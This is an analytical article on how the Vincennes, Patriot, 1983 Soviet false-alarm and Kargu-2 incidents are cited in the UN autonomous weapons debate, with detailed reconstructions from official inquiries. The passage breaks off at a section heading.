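# How military automation incidents are used in the autonomous weapons debate

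## What the debate is about and which incidents it cites

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. For twelve years governments have argued over whether such weapons need their own rules, mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus. Few such weapons have a public combat record, so all sides cite older military systems that automated part of detecting, classifying or firing. Four incidents come up repeatedly: the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, a Soviet warning system falsely reported a missile attack in 1983, and Kargu-2 drones allegedly attacked fighters in Libya in 2020.

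### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows US policy as Horowitz (2025) describes it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on these weapons in 2023. The UN wording is similar. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses and drafts rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), spent three years on a text. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person sets the target criteria beforehand.

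When the group settled its final wording in September 2026, the chair said for the record that the test is what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. Under the chair's test, an air-defence system with an automatic mode could count as autonomous even if its crew seldom uses that mode. The 2025 draft, however, allowed for certain types of system to be excluded later.

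In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three ways people can control such machines, based on what the human has to do.

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. For example, a car may propose a lane change and do nothing until the driver confirms. Scharre's example of a semi-autonomous weapon is the HARM, a US anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. Nobody steers it after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes. It is of little use unless the crew fires it at a known or likely radar, so a person has in effect chosen the target.

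In supervised autonomous operation, a machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US warships since 1980, can run this way. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more threats are coming in than a human can track.

When a system operates fully autonomously, nobody can intervene in time. A thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous because the owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home. The Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operators know only roughly where the radars may be, and they may have no way to call it back.

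Many writers call these arrangements human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Horowitz would drop the phrases because they suggest a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. Scharre keeps them because they track how long a system can fail before a person can correct it. A formal right to intervene can give a person very little actual control. Scharre gives the example of an inattentive driver who has to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic, and calls this "merely the illusion of control".

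### Why Aegis and Patriot serve as the track record

Aegis is the combat system aboard US cruisers and destroyers, including the Vincennes. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Both track objects by radar, classify them and, under defined conditions, can engage them without a human firing each shot. In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites both systems, along with Phalanx and Harpy, and says that autonomy in weapons has existed for half a century.

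Aegis and Patriot usually operate under human approval or supervision, so neither is a clear example of a weapon acting on its own, but they are the closest thing autonomous weapons have to a track record. Both have been in service for decades and have been fired in war, and when they hit the wrong aircraft, official inquiries examined what the equipment had displayed and what the crew had done. There is much less evidence about newer cases. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a campaigner who points to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but press reports seldom establish whether a person approved a drone strike.

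The incident record has limits that affect almost every argument based on it. When a supervised system shoots down an aircraft, both people and equipment contribute, and it takes work to determine what each contributed. Aegis and Patriot also use an older kind of software, rule-based automation, in which engineers write the criteria, so investigators can later trace why a given input produced a given output. Machine-learning systems derive their criteria from data, and ARI argues that their behaviour outside their training conditions is not reliably predictable. Air defence is also a more bounded task than finding vehicles or people in a city.

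### Who wants what in 2026

Supporters of binding rules are by far the largest group. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations for the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The conference ended with two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also support regulation.

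Most members of this camp want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so the word "ban" describes their position poorly. Human Rights Watch (2026) backed a GGE draft with that structure. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to keep the draft's prohibition on using any whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also asks them to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. This last restriction addresses targets whose status changes, such as a civilian bus that briefly carried soldiers but may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. Such rules would seem to let a ship use an automatic gun against incoming missiles. Limiting target types would not by itself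 have prevented the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns, in which crews or equipment mistook an aircraft for a legitimate military target. Those incidents are relevant mainly to the demand for predictable effects.

The United States, Russia and Israel lead the states that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. Türkiye told the GGE in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. At a meeting the following week, Russia's delegate said that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and saw big advantages in the weapons, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. In a working paper that Edwards quotes, it argued that appropriate use of autonomous functions can "reduce the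 risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities".

Among analysts, Horowitz defends the US approach, which prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a human to approve each engagement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that calls for a ban were premature because military robots could reduce civilian casualties. This camp makes a legal claim, that current law covers the weapons, and an empirical claim, that the weapons spare civilians. The incidents bear far more directly on the empirical claim, which a government could accept and still want a treaty.

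Some states take positions between the two camps. The UK, Germany and France proposed negotiations that would leave open whether the result is binding, The Straits Times reported. China supports developing rules within the CCW but did not say in its September statement whether they should be binding.

Safety researchers instead study how these weapons fail and how much a person can do about it. Scharre assumes that lawful use is possible in at least some settings, such as undersea warfare with no civilians present, and looks only at accidents. A person who approves each shot can halt a failing weapon after the first mistake, while an autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Every copy of the same software may also share the flaw. Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different risk and prefers teams of humans and machines wherever possible.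 Scharre does not call for a ban, but Stop Killer Robots hosts the paper on its website.

ARI also wants to keep the military benefits of autonomy. It asks Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. The rule would include waivers for commanders and exempt time-critical defensive systems. That exemption could well cover Patriot, whose accidents supply much of ARI's evidence.

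### The four incidents

| Incident | System | Who decided | Harm | How firm the facts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 3 July 1988, Persian Gulf | Aegis, a shipborne combat system | The captain authorised the launch | All 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 died | Firm on the sequence, thanks to a US Navy inquiry and data that the ship recorded; disputed on why the crew erred and on responsibility |
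| Patriot, March and April 2003, Iraq war | Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system | A crew fired on a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile; an order to ready launchers set off an automatic launch at a US Navy F/A-18 | Three aircrew died, two British and one American | Firm in outline, from British and US military investigations; less complete on some technical details |
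| False alarm, 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellite early-warning system, with no weapon of its own | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm | None | Firm that the alarm was false; much of the detail comes from Petrov's later accounts, and historians dispute how near a launch was |
| Kargu-2, 2020, Libya | Turkish-made attack drone | Unknown: an operator or the drone itself | No confirmed casualties | Weak: a short passage in a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which does not establish that a drone chose its own target |

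The more autonomy an incident is said to involve, the weaker the evidence for it. In the three incidents whose main facts are well established, people took part in the decision, and the automated system in the 1983 incident could only issue warnings. No one has confirmed the one alleged case of a drone attacking people on its own. The F/A-18 shootdown comes closest to a machine firing when no one meant it to, but a person had given an order first.

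### Three uses of an incident

Writers cite these events in support of quite different kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence.

A single incident can prove that something is possible, provided that the facts are secure and the case is really of the type in question. The Vincennes shootdown proves that a trained crew with an advanced automated system can mistake an airliner for a fighter, but not that an autonomous weapon would do the same, because the captain made the decision. The 1983 alarm proves that a person can recognise a machine's false report. The Kargu-2 case would prove that a drone has attacked people without human approval, but no one has been able to confirm that it did.

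Claims about how often something happens are much harder to support. They need a count of failures, a count of the occasions when one could have occurred, and some assurance that nobody chose the cases because they were dramatic. The four famous incidents meet none of these conditions, since few people write about the Patriot crew that correctly held its fire. Patriot's error rate in 2003 also looks very different when calculated per missile fired rather than per friendly aircraft tracked.

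Both camps make claims about rates without giving the numbers. The Straits Times summarises campaigners as saying that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably, "raising the risk of fatal errors". A single case could support the claim that they behave unpredictably, but the claim about risk is a claim about rates. The US statement that autonomy reduces risk to civilians is also about rates, and because it makes a comparison, it needs figures for weapons with and without the autonomous functions. Horowitz says the Phalanx has operated safely for decades but gives no tally of engagements or errors.

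The third use is to illustrate a mechanism, the steps by which things went wrong. It requires a detailed record of the event and a reason to expect the same steps elsewhere. Safety researchers rely on this use most, and they also draw on incidents that did not involve weapons. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and eight F-22 fighters whose computers shut down as they crossed the international date line because of a fault that testing had missed. The more alike two systems are, the more a lesson from one applies to the other. The order that launched a Patriot missile at the F/A-18 is a warning for any weapon whose main safeguard is a change of mode that its operators may misunderstand under pressure. It is much less useful for understanding how a drone's image-recognition software might mistake a tractor for a tank.

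## What people and machines did in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In each of the three shootdowns, sensors collected data on an object, and software or a person labelled it. Displays and voice circuits carried that label to other people, one of whom authorised fire or set the weapon so that it could fire. Aboard the Vincennes, the equipment recorded the airliner correctly, but the crew misreported it. Patriot's software mislabelled the British Tornado, and the crew accepted the label. Published accounts of the F/A-18 loss differ on what the radar was tracking.

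### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry. His findings appear with reviews by two of his superiors in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), often called the Fogarty report. He relied heavily on tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which recorded each aircraft's position, speed and altitude second by second. The tapes also recorded replies to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which an aircraft identifies itself by answering a coded query. They did not record what the captain, his air-warfare adviser and one other senior officer had called up on their own displays. Fogarty also had no access to the airliner's flight recorder.

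The Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, had been firing on Iranian gunboats for four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988. The plane, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, was 27 minutes behind schedule. It climbed normally inside a civil air corridor 20 nautical miles wide, about three miles off the centre line, and transmitted 6760, the code the control tower had assigned. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

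| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | First radar contact, IFF code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
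| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 ft | The captain lets the 20-mile mark pass without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile launches; several operators later recall an altitude of 6,000 to 8,000 ft |

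Aegis did not classify the aircraft as a fighter or any other type. In his review of the Fogarty report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. People had to make that identification, and the radar operators could not even tell how large a contact was. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with a hold on its fire, and it played no part in the shootdown.

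The F-14 label came from an IFF mix-up. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that queried whatever lay at a chosen range, and its query window did not follow moving aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew towards the ship and the window stayed near the airfield. The indicator then showed code 1100 in Mode II, a military form of IFF. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because a layer of air near the surface was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Nobody identified that aircraft. The main Aegis computers, which attach IFF replies to particular tracks, only ever held code 6760 for the airliner.

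Once the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, most of the team treated the identification as settled. An operator added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large display. One officer stood up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. Two crew members on another frigate, the Sides, about 18 miles away, concluded from the aircraft's code and altitude that it was an airliner carrying pilgrims. Their captain also judged it harmless, because he had seen no radar emissions from it and knew that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He was under less pressure than the captain of the Vincennes, though, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

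According to the inquiry, the Vincennes crew sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the international frequency because he was busy climbing and communicating with two air traffic control centres. A pilot who did hear a warning might not have known which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty recommended that ships quote the aircraft's IFF code in future.

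The altitude error is harder to explain. In successive warnings the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 ft, so they were reading a climb from their equipment. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the team informed of nearby contacts, then began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported this, though Crowe was not sure they had reached the conclusion independently. The tapes show an uninterrupted climb to 13,500 ft, where the first missile hit, and crew on the Sides also remembered the aircraft rising.

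Fogarty offered several explanations. The coordinator may have called out only distances, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have swapped distance and altitude when reading the console. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they expect. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 ft, which matched the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the hit. The ship's after-action report used the same figure.

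The tapes show that the airliner's track number changed early on, from 4474 to 4131. At 06:52 an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 385. They may have confused the two aircraft, but Fogarty found that no other aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the engagement, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

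Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. His superior at headquarters agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft first. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because no electronic emissions confirmed that the aircraft was a fighter. His air-warfare adviser then passed on the reports that it was descending without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers turned the firing key at about 06:54.

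The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought a captain who had relied only on the Aegis data "might not have engaged". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent had decided the outcome, because without them the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that was closing on the ship and not answering. At a news conference covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he said Rogers never got clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

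Fogarty and Crist seem to have a better case than Crowe. They argue that accurate reports could have changed Rogers's decision, whereas Crowe's view implies that the practice of treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile endangered the airliner whatever the crew reported. Rogers had already waited past the point when he first meant to fire, which suggests he was still weighing evidence, and several of the reasons he later gave for firing were false. Still, nobody can show that accurate reports would have changed his decision.

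Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by US personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. All of these judgments about responsibility came from the armed forces that had fired the missiles, so they are less reliable than the recorded data.

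### The RAF Tornado

Sources date the Tornado shootdown to 22, 23 or 24 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, puts it at 23:48 on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The time difference explains why FlightGlobal gives 23 March. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), published before any investigation had reported, gives 24 March. That date looks like a mistake and may come from a different incident, since NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes an American F-16 pilot firing on a Patriot battery two days after the Tornado loss.

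The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft, which had begun to descend. Patriot's software compares an object's flight profile and IFF response with stored criteria, and the Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the Tornado at 17,938 ft, killing both airmen.

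According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The figures may measure different intervals, since the three minutes include the time after launch, which the crew could not use to decide. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

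The Patriot's classification was wrong, but the software applied its criteria as written. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. On the Vincennes, people rather than software made every classification.

The battery then received no IFF reply from the Tornado, so it lacked the main protection against a false match. It could query Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, and its equipment was working. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the crew had no cockpit warning of it. A ground check before the engines started had found nothing wrong. A British missile unit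 that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a fault either, but investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor because it made the accident more likely. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped, since a power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

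The British Board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, a phrase that can mislead readers who come from the autonomous weapons debate. It meant that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

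The Board named several other factors: the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles, a firing doctrine and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, the aircraft's route, and misleading instructions for flying without IFF. Controllers had a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but it worked only if the aircrew knew about the failure.

US Central Command's separate investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named Patriot's criteria and rules as well as the IFF fault. The two governments agreed on what had happened, but the short American statement might leave a reader thinking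 that the IFF fault alone explained the shootdown. The fault was fatal only because Patriot's criteria could match a descending jet to a missile.

### What the Defense Science Board found about IFF

Between August 2003 and June 2004, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its full report is classified, but the board wrote in the public summary that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" (Defense Science Board, 2005). Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the resources to fix it permanently.

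This finding covers the whole identification system, including equipment on aircraft and on the ground, and does not explain each shootdown. The RAF Board found that the Tornado's fault was in the aircraft. The Defense Science Board warns in its summary that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. The summary does not establish whether IFF failed in the F/A-18 case, so it does not support attributing both losses to faulty IFF.

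The Defense Science Board also found that air-defence units shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

According to the summary, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. It was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it could fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A correct label of "aircraft" would therefore have put both jets outside the categories that the crews were there to shoot at. Crews who had no intention of fighting aircraft could still fire on one if Patriot classified it as a missile.

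### Two accounts of the F/A-18 loss

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over Baghdad. Patriot missiles hit his aircraft near Karbala in central Iraq and killed him. Sources differ on the date of this shootdown too, probably for the same reason as with the Tornado. *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-submitted Aviation Safety Network entry, gives 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in GMT.

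Larry Lewis, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA, described the event in a paper on human control of autonomous weapons (CNA, 2018). An E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking the two jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot's radar was also tracking them, but its operators had labelled them unknown and did not connect their track with the E-3's. The software then misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the unit was defending. An operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later.

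Scharre, drawing on the work of John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory, writes that Patriot showed an incoming missile where there was none. The battery had been left in automatic fire mode, so it launched an interceptor, which hit White's F/A-18 for reasons that investigators never settled. On this account, the software did not mistake the aircraft for a missile, because the track that triggered the launch did not correspond to any real object.

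US Central Command's findings are closer to Lewis's version. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it. Each report made everyone more confident, but the second may have added little evidence, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same error for the same reason. The public summary does not explain why the operators were fooled.

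News reports of the same findings differ on what the command centre ordered. According to The Washington Post, it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News reported that it ordered the battery into launch status, after which two missiles launched, and that soldiers broke the rules for obtaining that status. Ordering a launch is a human decision to attack, but ordering a battery to prepare may not be if the person who gives the order expects another chance to decide. NBC's version fits the automatic launch that both Lewis and Scharre describe, while the Post's wording allows for a deliberate shot.

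Most of the published evidence supports Lewis's account of what the radar was tracking. The Defense Science Board also wrote that Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a ballistic missile, but its support is not fully independent because Lewis was among those who briefed its task force. False tracks are at least plausible. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quoted a CBS report that Patriot crews had seen missile targets that did not exist, though this does not show that a false track caused White's death.

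If Lewis is right, the F/A-18 loss resembles the Tornado loss, because Patriot misclassified a friendly jet as a missile in both cases, within eleven days. When the F/A-18 was shot down, another aircraft already had the correct identification. Better data sharing could have prevented the shootdown, and so could an operator who checked the track before giving the order. The case would then support both people who want an informed human check before a weapon fires and people who want machines to combine more sources of data.

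If Scharre is right, better recognition of friendly aircraft would have helped much less. A false track is not a real aircraft with IFF equipment, so a query would have gone unanswered even if White's equipment was working perfectly. An operator could still have prevented the launch by doubting the track or keeping the launchers out of automatic mode. The case would then be evidence about how an armed automatic system responds to bad input, and about harm that nobody could have foreseen from the target shown on the screen.

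In both accounts, the missiles launched automatically, but only because people had put or left the launchers in a mode that allowed it. Lewis presents the case as an example of fallible human judgment. In the CNA paper, he traces it to earlier choices, including not setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and not training operators to compare their tracks with other sources. Scharre gives more weight to the automatic mode because it removed the pause in which a person might have noticed the mistake.

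### Each step by person, machine or link

A link is anything that carries information between people and machines, such as a display, an IFF exchange, a data connection or a voice circuit. Some steps fall under more than one category. People wrote the software's criteria and chose its settings, so a step under "machine" may reflect an earlier human decision.

| Incident | Step | Person, machine or link | How firm |
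|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Radar and IFF data show a climbing aircraft with code 6760 | Machine, working correctly | Firm, from the ship's tapes |
| Vincennes | The IFF query window stays near the airfield while the airliner flies on | Link | Probable |
| Vincennes | The supervisor connects a military code with the airliner and announces a possible F-14 | Person, using misleading output from the link | Firm |
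| Vincennes | Radio warnings bring no response | Link | Firm; whether the pilot heard them is unknown |
| Vincennes | Operators report a descent while the aircraft climbs | Person | Firm that the reports were wrong; cause disputed |
| Vincennes | The adviser passes on the descent without checking it | Person | Firm |
| Vincennes | The captain authorises fire | Person | Firm |
| Tornado | The aircraft's IFF does not reply, and no cockpit warning appears | Machine, aboard the aircraft | Firm that no reply came; power failure probable |
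| Tornado | The battery lacks Mode 1 codes and a direct connection to headquarters | Link | Firm; effect on the outcome uncertain |
| Tornado | Software classifies the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Machine, using broad criteria that people had set | Firm |
| Tornado | The crew accepts the classification and fires | Person | Firm |
| F/A-18 | The E-3's friendly identification does not become attached to Patriot's track | Link | Lewis's account |
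| F/A-18 | Patriot shows a ballistic missile | Machine | Disputed: a misclassified aircraft (Lewis) or a false track (Scharre) |
| F/A-18 | Reports from two batteries increase confidence in the missile | Link and person | Central Command's finding |
| F/A-18 | An order prepares the launchers to fire | Person | Well supported; the Post describes an order to launch |
| F/A-18 | The missiles launch | Machine | Automatic according to both Lewis and Scharre |
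| F/A-18 | A missile hits White's aircraft | Machine | Firm that it hit; unexplained if the track was false |

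## The argument that past failures show autonomous weapons to be unpredictable

Some supporters of a ban argue from accidents like the three shootdowns to a conclusion about weapons with even less human involvement. Campaigners and safety researchers each supply parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Automated weapons have already killed the wrong people in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. The more autonomy a weapon has, the harder it is to foresee what it will do.
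3. Autonomy also removes the person who could stop a failing weapon.
4. Testing cannot find every failure in advance.
5. Governments should therefore ban autonomous weapons or limit them tightly.

The first four statements are factual claims, but the conclusion also requires a judgment that the risk outweighs the weapons' military and humanitarian value.

### What campaigners say about the incidents

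The incidents play a small part in the campaigners' own case. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any existed. It argues mainly that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, would lack compassion, and would leave nobody accountable for unlawful killings. The main text discusses neither the Vincennes nor Patriot. The Vincennes appears in two footnotes. One leaves the cause of the shootdown open and concludes only that "great care should be employed in the use of automatic weapons defense systems". Both wrongly link the ship's Phalanx gun to the shootdown, though it never fired at the airliner.

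Human Rights Watch did not ask governments to ban the Phalanx or similar defences. It classed them as "automatic" because they follow a programmed sequence in a structured setting, whereas an autonomous robot works in an open one. They seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at incoming munitions, although Human Rights Watch worried that an operator might have only half a second to override them. In a review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) accepted lighter regulation for supervised weapons that defend against missile attacks and do not select people as targets. Its proposed ban still covered weapons whose supervisors had too little time to intervene.

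Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, made a similar distinction in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020). He does not count the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome as fully autonomous, because they are local and defensive, do not target humans, and operate only when people switch them on in an emergency. He admits that the distinction is a fine one.

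Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty that would prohibit only weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is a contested standard that requires people to have real understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. The treaty would regulate other weapons through requirements such as predictability, an operator's ability to intervene, and limits on targets, area and duration.

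Recent campaign material is mostly about current and future wars. An August briefing from Stop Killer Robots (2026) links to press reports on drones in Ukraine, US use of AI in operations against Iran, and Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli army. Days before the November review conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing military technology.

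ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". This is easy to confuse with a claim about accidents, but it can be true of a weapon that works perfectly. For example, the people who launch a Harpy do not know which radar it will hit. The shootdowns offer little support for the ICRC's claim, because in each case people were looking at a particular track and misidentified it.

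Other critics of autonomous weapons rely on the incidents far more. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, in 2020. It uses them to identify problems in how people and machines work together, which is different from claiming that a weapon behaved unpredictably on its own.

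### Normal accident theory

The theory behind the argument comes from Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Scharre applies it to autonomous weapons, as does UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute. Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is so little slack between the parts that one failure sets off the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", though they can be rare, because they follow from the way the system is built.

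The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Scharre recounts it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this happened in 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was small and preventable, but nobody had anticipated the combination.

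Scharre sees the same pattern in the Tornado shootdown, which required a wrong classification, a silent IFF system and a crew that trusted the machine. UNIDIR adds that backups can themselves cause accidents. Backups, which include human supervisors, create more hidden interactions between components, and people take more risks when they expect something else to catch their mistakes.

A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run hazardous technology very safely through training, constant attention to possible failures and learning from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and has since lost one submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy this approach across all their autonomous weapons. UNIDIR questions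 whether a careful culture among operators would be enough once a weapon operates largely beyond their control. Still, the submarine record suggests that accident rates depend heavily on who runs a system and how, even if no system is perfectly safe.

### How far the shootdowns came as a surprise

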